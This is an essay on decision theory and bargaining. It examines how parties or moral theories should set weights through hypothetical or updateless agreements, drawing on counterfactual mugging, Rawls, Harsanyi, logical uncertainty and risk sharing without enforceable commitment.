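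The post is mainly about cooperation between agents who live too far apart in the universe to communicate. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that if such agents reason alike, one agent's decision to help the others is evidence that they will help it in return. They can benefit most from cooperating if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, so they need to choose the same weights without communicating.

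Under Gloor's "updateless compromise", the agents would apply variance normalisation to what they knew at a hypothetical "point of precommitment". They would ignore anything they had learned since then about which values were easy or hard to benefit. The point might be when an agent first understood decision theory well enough to see the advantages, or much earlier.

### Weights for a cake machine

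Oesterheld wants weights that give every party the same expected gain from cooperating. He objects to range normalisation because it can leave a party worse off than having no agreement. If a millionaire and a beggar give their preferences equal weight, for example, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. But expected gains depend on what the parties know, so his standard also gives different weights at different dates.

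His example has two agents and a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. On day one, they don't know which flavour the machine makes. On day two, they learn that it makes vanilla. Each agent can then press one of two buttons. The first sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. They can't communicate, but they reason in the same way.

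On day one, the situation is symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. These weights send all the vanilla cake to agent 2. On day two, variance normalisation would double agent 1's weight, so that a piece of vanilla cake counts equally whoever gets it. Each agent would then press the button that sends the larger amount to the other. If the smaller amount is one unit and the two flavours were equally likely on day one, the utilities are as follows:

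| Weights | Agent 1, vanilla machine | Agent 2, vanilla machine | Each agent's expectation on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Fixed on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both agents do better by recomputing the weights than by not cooperating, whichever flavour the machine makes. Fixing the weights on day one is better still in expectation, but agent 1 then gets nothing if the machine makes vanilla. Oesterheld concludes that both should commit to the day-one weights. He also thinks that information that would shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that people should become updateless before they come across it.

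He doubts that the weights would change much in the case that interests him. An agent would need to reliably know what choices others face throughout the universe to tell which values had gained, and a value that does badly here may do well elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two-world example, where a single measurement multiplies the stakes for A.

The two agents lived through day one, so the example supports keeping a commitment they actually made, and perhaps acting on one they could have made but didn't. If they had first heard of the machine on day two, already knowing that it made vanilla cake, agent 1 would need a further reason to imagine not knowing the flavour.

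### Weights that an ignorant party would refuse

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein accepts that cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum, but argues against setting the weights by normalisation. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to increase player 2's by 3. Player 2 can either act selfishly or do something that lowers player 1's utility by 3 and their own by 1. If all four combinations of acts are equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so variance normalisation gives them equal weights. The weighted sum is then highest when player 1 gives up the unit and player 2 acts selfishly, which leaves player 1 with −1 instead of the 0 they would have had without a deal.

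Treutlein adds that the objection still holds if the players are updateless. Even an updateless player needs some prior beliefs to judge a deal, and will refuse it if those beliefs imply an expected loss. His example is extreme because nothing player 2 can do would help player 1, so no deal could benefit both. But normalised weights can fail in the same way even when such a deal exists, as early range weights do in the two-world example when the large world has a probability of 0.99.

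An agent therefore can't defend counterfactual weights just by saying that it would have chosen them in ignorance. If the defence is that every value would have agreed, the agent has to check that each value would have expected to gain.

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly, with the Nash bargaining solution as a likely candidate, and to derive the weights from it. This solution depends on what each party would get without an agreement, which is unclear if nobody has bargained. We could assume that each party would pursue its own aims, or that it would threaten to do something else to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that bargaining under threats can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own aims. The choice between these assumptions can change the terms of a missed or imagined agreement, whereas the terms of an actual agreement are already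 settled, even if they resulted from threats.

### Fairness agreements between worldviews

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, considered using hypothetical deals to divide a large charitable budget. He suggested treating worldviews as if they were agents with different goals. Suppose one worldview gives most weight to the long-term future and another to the near term. They might agree that the long-term worldview gets more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse in the next century rises above one threshold, and that the near-term worldview gets more if the risk falls below another.

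That deal concerns future discoveries. A "fairness agreement" applies the same idea to discoveries the funder has already made. The funder imagines that the worldviews made a deal before anyone knew about the major global risks, then uses present knowledge to carry it out. If the risks are larger than one would have expected before looking into them, the long-term worldview gets more than its original share.

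The effect is to move money toward worldviews with unusually good opportunities by their own standards. In an example from Open Philanthropy's post, a worldview concerned with humans usually has opportunities to improve a year of human life for $500, but a rare one would improve 2 million years for $1 million, which is 1,000 times as cost-effective. If the funder counts a year of a chicken's life as 0.5% of a human's, campaigns for hens might still do two and a half times as much good per dollar. A funder that used this single scale would pass up the rare opportunity, though Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking it.

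He expected fairness agreements to favour the long-term worldview. If his organisation was right about the coming effects of AI, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other philanthropists were working on it. Partly for these reasons, he thought long-term causes would probably get at least half of the available money.

Dai's imagined deal had the opposite result, since it took votes away from the delegates who cared most about the long-term future. Dai asked how much value the future could contain, while Karnofsky asked how good the opportunities to protect it were. Someone who accepted both arguments would have to combine them in one deal, and the result would depend on which facts they imagined not knowing.

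Hindsight makes the calculation harder. To decide whether an opportunity is surprisingly good, the funder has to estimate what it would have expected before studying the subject, even though it now knows which worldview each estimate will favour. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements in practice. A written agreement with numerical thresholds would avoid this problem, though the funder would still have to estimate the risks.

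Coefficient Giving, as it now calls itself, had already used an imagined agreement to support dividing its money. In its original essay on worldview diversification, it argued that people with different fundamental values would probably agree, behind a veil of ignorance, that anyone who ended up with outsized resources should divide them among worldviews. More recently, it has explained that worldviews differ in their empirical beliefs and strategies as well as their values, and that smaller donors may reasonably focus on one area. To the extent that worldviews disagree about facts, the funder can assign probabilities instead of imagining a bargain.

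### Dworkin's objection

In 1973, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls's use of the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because they would have accepted that price on Monday.

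Defenders of updateless choice can reply that they don't rely on consent. The person who pays Omega owes it nothing, and pays only because paying is part of the best policy. The painting case is also different because nobody would have rewarded the owner for being willing to sell after learning the painting's value, whereas Omega gives $10,000 only to people who would pay after tails.

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary case. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. The person it wants to sell to is out, so their neighbour Bob buys a ticket for them, and it loses. Some readers thought the person should repay Bob, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that the two are friends, and that repaying Bob encourages future favours. It was also unclear whether Bob would have handed over the prize only to someone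 who would have repaid him. So we can think Bob should get his money back without accepting that a hypothetical agreement creates a debt.

Dworkin allowed that asking what people would have agreed to can draw attention to another reason why a rule is fair. For weights, that reason might be the principle of equal say. But then the principle itself has to justify the choice of date, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, for instance, base their units on a fundamental prior without claiming that any theory would have agreed to this.

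The objection doesn't apply to actual commitments. It is a problem for missed commitments if their authority is supposed to come from consent, and a bigger problem for imagined commitments, because nobody was ever in a position to consent. It matters most when the values belong to different people, because imposing a loss on someone usually requires their agreement or some other strong reason. If A and B are moral theories in one person's mind, nobody's consent is missing, and the question is whether the policy is a good one for that person to follow.

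### Doubts about who would join

Gloor was himself sceptical of updateless compromise. He doubted that people could reason as if they didn't know what they know, or carry out the deal after learning that they had lost. People may also fail to keep actual promises once they learn they have lost, although a contract can include a penalty for breaking it.

He also doubted that there was ever a true state of ignorance to return to. Even people who have thought little about the deal have a rough idea of whether their values would gain from it. If someone commits because they expect to win, their decision is no evidence that people who expect to lose will commit too, and without those people there is nothing to gain. Gloor coined the word "superrationalizing" for a wider form of this mistake, in which people believe they are following a general rule but chose it because of something peculiar to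 their own position.

This is a serious problem for distant agents, who depend on each other to reason similarly. It is less serious for one agent that sets the weights for both A and B, because nobody else has to join. But that agent could still choose the state of ignorance that favours the value it already prefers. In an actual negotiation, the parties may guess who will win, but those who expect to lose can refuse or demand better terms.

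Gloor suggested a more cautious commitment, in which people agree now to be updateless if they conclude, after further thought, that an earlier commitment would have been rational. This would let them postpone the philosophical question without losing the benefit of committing early, but they would have to answer it later, when they might know which side they were on.

A commenter on Dai's 2014 post about the moral parliament asked what was wrong with acting as if the delegates had made their deal. Dai knew of no specific argument against it, but he found the conclusion counterintuitive, thought updateless decision theory might be wrong in general, and noted that nobody knew what its mathematics implied for humans. He also found that he still seemed to care about our universe's resources even when he pretended to be certain it was small. That feeling doesn't refute the deal, because people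 can still want the money after they lose a bet.

Dai also wondered whether there is any answer to how a person should handle moral uncertainty. If they should do what an ideal version of themselves would recommend, that version would presumably know the correct morality and tell them to follow it. A commenter replied that people who don't understand decision theory can still follow rules of thumb from people who do and who are on their side. Dai's suggestion would undermine actual commitments between moral theories as well as hypothetical ones, because an adviser who knew which theory was correct would see no reason to honour promises to the others. The complaint that a person might be unable to do much more for the future if the universe proved vast also applies to both kinds of commitment, since an actual agreement would not make them any more capable.

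The size of the loss may also be a reason for caution. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* changed Omega's demand from $100 to the murder of fifteen people. Some said they would still comply, but one replied that a person who seemed to face this choice was more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. A similar doubt is reasonable when a long argument about imaginary delegates would take nearly all the influence away from a theory that the person still finds convincing. An actual commitment leaves less room for this kind of error, because the person can check what they promised.

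## How much to forget, including facts of mathematics

An agent that acts on an agreement nobody made has to work out its terms, which depend on what the agent imagines the parties didn't know. Counterfactual normalising therefore has to specify the state of knowledge from which the agent sets the weights.

### How the terms depend on the starting point

In the two-world example, the starting point determines p, the probability the parties assign to the large world. Suppose A and B use Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

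| p | A's share of effort, small world | A's share of effort, large world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.505 |

When p is below 0.01, A gets all the effort in the large world, and its share in the small one is

½ × (1 − 99p/(1 − p))

When p is between 0.01 and 0.5, A gets everything in the large world and nothing in the small one. Above 0.5, A still gets nothing in the small world, and its share of the large one is 1/(2p).

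An agent that knows the world is small would split its effort evenly if it imagined no agreement. If it imagines an agreement between parties who gave the large world one chance in a thousand, A loses a tenth of its share. At one chance in a hundred, A loses its whole share. Each agreement, judged by its own p, is at least as good for both values as an even split. Requiring that neither value lose in expectation therefore doesn't determine which p to use.

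The result becomes more sensitive as the stakes rise. If full effort for A achieved R units in the large world instead of 99, A would lose its whole share of the small world once p reached 1/(R + 1). If R were 10¹⁰⁰, almost any doubt about the size of the world would be enough to eliminate that share.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's veil

The best-known imagined agreements hide people's identities. Harsanyi described someone who knows how each person would fare under every arrangement, but has an equal chance of being any of them. With n people, that person's expected utility is

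(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

so choosing behind this veil means giving everyone equal weight.

Rawls's veil is thicker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his parties don't know their personal characteristics, their social and historical circumstances, or their own conceptions of the good. A person who held A or B therefore wouldn't know which. The parties do know some interests that everyone shares, and the general facts of psychology, economics, biology and other sciences.

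Rawls also gave the parties no probabilities of turning out to be one person or another. He argued that they would then follow the maximin rule, which picks the arrangement whose worst position is best. Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, place this argument in the middle period of Rawls's work, between early strategic models and a later appeal to what is reasonable.

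Suppose one arrangement gives nine people 10 units of utility each and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 8. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first because its average is higher, at 9.1. Maximin ranks the second higher because nobody gets less than 8. It gives all the weight to whoever is worst off, so a person's weight can change between arrangements.

Both rules need a common unit when we apply them to utilities. Rawls compared people's shares of basic goods, such as income and liberties, not their utilities. If the figures in the original two-world table already share a unit, equal weights make A and B tie in the small world and give A all the effort in the large one. Maximin gives A half the effort in the small world but only a hundredth in the large one, since 0.01 × 99 equals 0.99 × 1.

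Neither veil hides the size of the universe, which is the fact that A and B would trade over. Parties who know the general facts of science presumably know it. Dai's delegates are in the opposite position, since they know which theory they represent but not the physics. Making Rawls's veil thick enough to allow the trade would require a further argument, because Rawls wanted to stop people from favouring themselves, and it isn't obvious that this requires them to forget physics.

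### Choosing a starting point

An agent could set the weights from several different states of knowledge:

| Starting point | What the agent sets aside | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Nothing | The values can't trade over facts the agent already knows |
| When it first understood the argument for such deals | Everything it has learned since | The weights depend on the order in which it learned things |
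| Before any physics | All observations of the world | It needs probabilities for every way the universe could be |
| Before any mathematics | Observations and the results of calculation | It needs probabilities for things that are impossible |

Armstrong pointed out to Dai that using even an idealised past still means choosing a time. Gloor doubted that there was a true original position to return to.

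Averaging the starting points doesn't solve the problem. If an agent can't decide between p = 0.001 and p = 0.99 and gives each a probability of 1/2, this is the same as choosing a single starting point with p just below 0.5. A then gets nothing in the small world and everything in the large one, a division that neither original starting point would have produced.

### The millionth digit of pi

Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, asks whether we should set aside mathematical knowledge too. In the paper's example, you wake up as an agent that wants only to maximise paperclips. Omega, the honest being from the counterfactual mugging, tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what the universe can produce and who controls it. The digit is odd, and you check the calculation yourself.

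| | Digit odd (the actual case) | Digit even |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | You | An agent that wants only staples |
| What the universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other. The deal would have given you an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of 10¹⁰.

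If the staple maximiser is right, we should honour deals we would have made if we hadn't known certain mathematical facts that we do know. Dai asks how far this extends, and what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staple maximiser is wrong, it's unclear whether you should have accepted the exchange even before you knew the digit.

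Dai gives the practical example of two people who are building an AI together and have to negotiate its goals. They don't know how capable it will be, or how efficiently it could pursue each person's aims. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions (early fixing), but the weights will probably look wrong once they know what the AI can achieve. They could instead have the AI set the weights later using a bargaining rule (renormalising), or bargain as if they knew even less than they do (counterfactual normalising).

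One commenter saw the same choice within a single person. The person's conflicting parts could merge by averaging their utility functions if there were no logical uncertainty. Because there is, they might do better to stay separate until they know more.

### Writing a program before doing the calculation

Another commenter on Dai's post argued for honouring the deal. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will later face a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI will gain or lose whatever the program does. Deciding whether the program should pay Omega when asked is then the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.

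An AI that gives each result a probability of 1/2 will take the bet, so it will write a program that pays. The commenter also assumed that an agent following a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing. It follows that the AI should pay even if it never wrote such a program and already knows the digit.

Nesov, who devised the original mugging, replied that an informed winner has no reason to share. In Dai's problem, a paperclip maximiser can get the 10²⁰ paperclips only if it lacks control and the agent in control gives them up. A winner who doesn't know that it has won may agree to share in case it has lost. Once it knows the digit, it knows that it can't receive that prize and that the loser has nothing to offer. Nesov also distinguished calculation from observation. An agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of two possible worlds it is in, whereas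 an agent that works out a digit learns that one of the worlds was never possible.

Dai asked what you should do if Omega described the problem before you could calculate the digit, and offered to replace you with an agent that would hand over control. The replacement seems clearly better, because it gives an even chance of getting the larger number of paperclips. Nesov changed his mind several times and concluded that he was confused about the problem. Dai said he was in a similar state.

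The argument about writing a program is strongest when someone actually writes one without knowing the result. Dai's paperclip maximiser never had that opportunity, because it wakes up after Omega has done the calculation. A commenter suggested reasoning from what one knew when one could first have made a general commitment. Someone who knew the first digit of pi at that moment, but not the millionth, would honour only deals about the millionth. For an AI, that moment might be when its programmers wrote it, so it would start from their knowledge of mathematics. This answers Dai's question about the first digit, but the answer depends on who made the agent and when.

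### Imagining different arithmetic

Nesov had already given a mathematical version of the mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), in which the 10,000th decimal digit of pi replaces the coin. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for the $100. Omega would have paid the $10,000 only if the digit had been odd.

To play its side of the game, Omega must work out what someone would do if the digit were different. Nesov suggested treating the person as a computer program. Omega finds the part that calculates the digit, replaces the result with the opposite one and runs the rest of the program.

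A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega had used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, so the result depends on how Omega happens to be programmed. Another example was the question of what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The usual method of multiplication gives 38, but someone who multiplied in binary might get a different answer.

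Nesov accepted that some changes are harder to make than others. A person's knowledge of a distant digit of pi can come from a single calculation, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything they know about numbers. He still thought the method could apply to both. A safer version is to ask what the person would do if someone told them the digit was even, which avoids impossible worlds. This has a definite answer because Omega can run the program with that statement as input.

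How Omega chose the question also matters. If it picked a position in pi at random, about half the possible digits would be odd, and the case would be much like a coin toss. If it searched for a position with an odd digit, there is less reason to treat the two results as equally likely. Nobody picked the size of the universe from a list, so an agent that sets aside what it knows about the size has no obvious probability to use instead.

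### Why probabilities for mathematical facts are hard to define

Ordinary probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi imply the value of every digit. Anyone who is certain of the axioms should therefore be certain of the millionth digit. People who give it an even chance of being odd break this rule because they haven't done the calculation. We need a further principle to determine which probabilities are reasonable for someone who has done only part of the calculation.

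The amount of calculation can change the terms of a deal. Suppose the world is large if a certain 1,000-digit number is prime, and small otherwise. About one such number in 2,300 is prime. Parties who had done no calculations would set p at about 0.0004, and the Nash bargain in the table above would give A 0.48 of the effort in the small world. The terms change if they test the number before they agree:

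| Calculation before the agreement | p | A's share of effort, small world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.48 |
| No factors found below 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| No factors found below 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Proof that the number isn't prime | 0 | 0.5 |

In every row, the number is the same and the world is small. A's share differs only because the parties stopped calculating at different points.

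Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for AI, proposed a compromise called policy selection in 2017. The agent thinks for a short time, then chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later. It really doesn't know those later results when it chooses, so it doesn't have to imagine that known mathematics is false. But it has to decide when to stop thinking without knowing what more thought would show, and if it stops too soon, it may commit to a bad policy. Dai later remarked, in a discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that early on nobody knew the open problems of updateless decision theory (UDT) would stay open for so long.

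### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A starting point may also leave out possibilities that the agent hasn't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that when an agent discovers such a possibility, it should revise its prior. The agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior.

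They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. The other driver can predict what she will do. If she commits to driving straight on, a normal driver will swerve, but a crazy one won't. If c is the probability that the driver is crazy, the commitment is worth −10c. A policy of swerving whenever the other driver doesn't is worth −1, because a normal driver will take advantage of it by driving straight on. Alice should therefore commit to driving on only if c is below 0.1.

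Suppose Alice commits without having thought of crazy drivers, and then sees the other car coming straight at her. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps going. An open-minded agent asks what c should have been, and swerves if the answer is more than 0.1. Unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, it doesn't treat the approaching car as evidence about this particular driver.

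An open-minded agent can be exploited. For example, a normal driver who foresees Alice's response can deliberately drive on so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that, by its current standards, looks best from the start. They prefer that the agent follow that policy, and they leave open how the approach should handle logical uncertainty and changes in the agent's values.

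Thinking of a new possibility can also overturn a bargain over weights. Suppose the parties thought the small and large worlds were equally likely, and the agent is in the large one, where the Nash bargain in the table gives A all the effort. The agent then thinks of a huge world in which full effort for A would achieve 9,999. If it decides that each world should have had a prior probability of 1/3, the new bargain gives A all the effort in the huge world and none in the other two. A therefore loses all its influence in the large world, although the agent has learned nothing new about that world.

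### Letting old facts count eventually

Demski developed the case for open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega asks someone for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have given them $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. An updateless agent pays every time, since the calculation never changes. Demski expects many readers to have doubts about paying by the hundredth week, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

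Several commenters were not persuaded, and one compared the case to a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski agreed that another of his examples was more persuasive. In it, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward agents that follow ordinary, updating decision theory everywhere else. An updateless agent on Earth will then refuse to pay Omega in order to earn the lizards' reward, even though it can see that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior also includes many strange possibilities like this one.

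A bargain made before learning any physics has the same problem. The prior would include worlds where A has far more at stake than in ours, and A's representatives would trade away their influence here for influence there. Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested that opposite possibilities, such as creatures that punish what the lizards reward, might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter thought the real task was to work out, through philosophy, which priors are reasonable.

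Demski suggests, as one option, that the agent be updateless only about fairly recent evidence. It always uses the probabilities it would have had at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. In the two-world example, with a lag of ten years and a p of 1/2, an agent that learns the world is small gives A nothing for ten years and then returns to an even split. If the world is large, A gets everything for ten years. A and B therefore keep some of the gains from trade, and neither is shut out permanently. Demski offers this as an illustration of how an agent could learn and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

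A reviewer of the post proposed dividing facts by subject instead, so that an agent would keep its prior about physics but learn from results in logic. A and B would then honour their deal if the agent discovered the size of the world with a telescope, but not if it worked out the size from known laws.

### Would an updateless agent stay that way?

One objection is that an agent that updates is dynamically inconsistent, and so has a reason to turn itself into one that never updates. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule. An agent with a poor prior might also want to change itself, and a reason to act that comes from its prior isn't necessarily a good one.

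*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that an updateless agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if its prior is coherent and it is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would already know the millionth digit of pi. The theorem therefore doesn't settle Dai's problem. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace logical omniscience with a weaker assumption, which allows errors that shrink to nothing on average as the agent learns.

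### Bargaining with a guaranteed minimum

The 2024 post also suggests treating the possible results of a coin toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose a person has $500 and Omega will make the same offer five times. Demski multiplies the person's final wealth under one result by their final wealth under the other. Paying twice leaves $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, for the highest possible product, 6.15 million. Paying once gives 4.2 million, paying three times gives 6.1 million and paying every time gives zero.

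The answer depends on assuming that, without an agreement, the person would have nothing in either case. If refusing Omega leaves them with $500, the version of the person who has to pay can only lose from an agreement. Demski accepts that this version has no reason to bargain over a single mugging, and imagines the payments as part of a larger agreement.

A year later, Demski (2025) gave a more precise proposal in *Geometric UDT*. His example is an AI that doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows and gives each a probability of 1/2. It will soon be able to find out. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

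If each possible value system gives weight only to what happens in the world where it is correct, the best policy is to find out which one is correct and act on it. This is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. If each instead gives equal weight to what happens in both worlds, making rainbows in both is worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while finding out what humans value is still worth 95. In that case, an updateless AI will make rainbows even if it has overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies.

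Demski proposes Nash bargaining between the possible value systems, with each getting at least what it could expect from an AI that updates in the ordinary way. In the puppy case, any change that helps one side hurts the other, so the AI makes whatever humans turn out to value. The result still maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, which Demski calls the fair prior. The fair prior can differ from the honest prior, which is what the agent actually believes.

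If renormalising sets the minimum in the two-world example, A and B are each sure of at least the expected utility of an even split. A still gets nothing in the small world when p is 0.5 or 0.75. Its share of the large world is about 0.75 when p is 0.5, compared with 1 in the table above, and about 0.58 when p is 0.75, compared with 0.67. B now gains from both agreements, whereas with a minimum of zero it got no more than it would from an even split. The terms still depend on p, so this minimum doesn't remove the need to choose a starting point.

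The proposal fails if one possible value system is the exact opposite of another. Then no change can help both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, even for a change that helps every other party. Demski acknowledges this flaw and suggests that the policy may need to satisfy only a large enough coalition.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* also questioned whether the AI makes a mistake in the puppy case. The commenter argued that if both value systems care about both worlds equally, there seems to be no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds describe what people care about. But if people have one true set of values and don't know what it is, the bargain protects them from an AI that ignores those values completely.

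## Keeping to fixed weights, and what to leave open

Fixed weights are useful only if people keep to them after learning which side has lost. In the negotiated plan for the two-world example, A gets nothing in the small world, so if the world turns out to be small, almost any new weights would be better for A. If A and B are the values of two people working together, the person who holds A then has a reason to leave. If they are moral theories in one person's mind, nobody can leave, but a person who isn't resolute may still find A convincing and abandon the plan.

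### Agreements made in good faith

Rawls (1999) called this problem the strains of commitment in *A Theory of Justice*. His parties choose principles once and for all, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they won't allow renegotiation if the outcome isn't what some of them hoped for. To agree in good faith, they must have reason to believe that they could keep to the terms even in the worst case. Rawls concluded that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose, because someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result, while a gambler can take a chance intending to win back any losses.

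Rawls used this point against average utilitarianism, which might require some people to accept worse prospects so that people already better off can gain. He doubted that anyone could promise this in good faith. A utilitarian can answer that the calculation already includes the harm of resentment and lost self-respect. But the strain also makes people more likely to break the agreement, and then nobody gets the utility it was supposed to produce.

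By this test, the person who holds A can't accept the negotiated plan while intending to demand new weights if the world is small. Rawls would set the test aside if every alternative carried a similar risk, but that exception doesn't apply here, because an even split gives A half the effort in either world. But his argument concerns people's freedom and life prospects, and smaller losses are easier to accept. For example, people who pay for fire insurance all their lives and never have a fire don't usually ask for their money back.

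### Rules that everyone wants to drop

Sometimes all the parties want to abandon a rule after learning more. Holmstrom and Myerson showed that this can happen even if the rule is efficient among those that give everyone a reason to be honest.

Suppose a farm has a heavy job on half of all days. Only the worker knows whether he is injured, and he reports his health before hearing whether there is a heavy job. He gets a utility of 2 from a day off and 1 from light work. The heavy job gives him 0 if he is healthy and −10 if he is injured. He and the owner agree that a healthy worker will do the heavy job when there is one and otherwise have the day off, while an injured worker will always do light work. A healthy worker then averages 1 whether or not he tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie.

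On a day without a heavy job, the owner would rather close the farm than find light work. The worker also prefers a day off, whatever his health, so both want to drop the rule for that day. But if they always drop it, a healthy worker who pretends to be injured will average 1.5, and the owner will have nobody for the heavy job.

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if the parties would never unanimously replace it, whatever they privately know. They proved that some rules are both durable and efficient. The negotiated plan in the two-world example doesn't have the farm's problem, because both parties learn the size of the world, and any change that then helps one of them harms the other. The risk is instead that A will leave without B's consent.

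### Sacrifices that a person can't make

The plan could also fail because the agent can't deliver what it promised. A commenter on Dai's 2014 post concluded that people who couldn't do much more for the long-term future if the universe is vast shouldn't do less for it if the universe is small.

In the two-world example, the objection rules out the trade only if the agent can't raise A's share of the large world above about 0.505. At a share of 0.5, A expects ½ × 0.5 × 99 = 24.75, which is less than the 25 it expects from an even split, because it has given up the small world. At a share of 0.6, A expects 29.7 and B expects 0.7, so both do better than under an even split. If the agent can raise A's share above the threshold, the parties need to adjust the terms to what the agent can do.

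### Weights that move only when someone would leave

Economists have found a middle course between fixing the weights and recomputing them. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) considers two people with uncertain incomes who help each other without an enforceable contract. Either can refuse to help at any time, but must live on their own income from then on. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall 2002) gives the rule for the best arrangement such people can sustain. The weights stay the same as long as both prefer to remain. When one would rather leave, the relative weights change by the smallest amount that makes that person willing to stay.

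Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, write this as

new wᵢ = wᵢ + γᵢ

where γᵢ is zero unless party i would otherwise leave.

Suppose the two farmers from the hail example face the same risk every year, with 100 sacks from whichever farm escapes, and each has a yearly discount factor of 0.5. Each farmer's utility is still the square root of the number of sacks he gets. With equal weights, both get 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07 every year, which has a present value of 14.14. If the lucky farmer instead keeps all 100 sacks and stops sharing, he gets a utility of 10 now and an average of 5 in each later year. This has a present value of 15, so he chooses to leave.

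To keep him, the arrangement has to raise his weight from 1 to 4/3. He then keeps 64 sacks and gives away 36. His utility is 8 this year and averages 7 in later years, which is also worth 15. If hail hits his farm the following year, the other farmer's weight becomes 4/3 of his. Each farmer expects a utility of 7 a year, compared with 7.07 from equal sharing and 5 from no sharing, so they keep nearly all the gain from sharing.

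Patience makes it easier to keep the weights fixed. If the discount factor is at least about 0.59, neither farmer wants to leave an equal division. Suppose it is 0.9, but the farmers start with weights that give one of them only 20 sacks a year. The first time that farmer escapes the hail, he will leave unless he gets at least 30.25 sacks a year from then on. His weight rises once, and neither farmer wants to leave after that. Kocherlakota proved more generally that if the parties can sustain at least one constant division, every efficient arrangement eventually settles on one.

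Marcet and Marimon point out that the higher weight also gives a party more in later periods, which spreads out over time what must be given up to keep that party from leaving. As when the parties have different discount rates, a planner can continue the plan only by using the updated weights.

There is some evidence that people share risks in this way. Ligon and colleagues tested the model on data from three Indian villages, where breaking an informal agreement might bring disapproval or a complaint to the village council. The model fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, which a model of complete sharing did not. It was worse at explaining why some households consumed more than others on average.

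### What A's power to leave costs

Suppose A can get a 0.2 share of the effort in the small world by leaving. The two-world example has no later years in which to reward A for staying, so A has to get at least 0.2 in that world.

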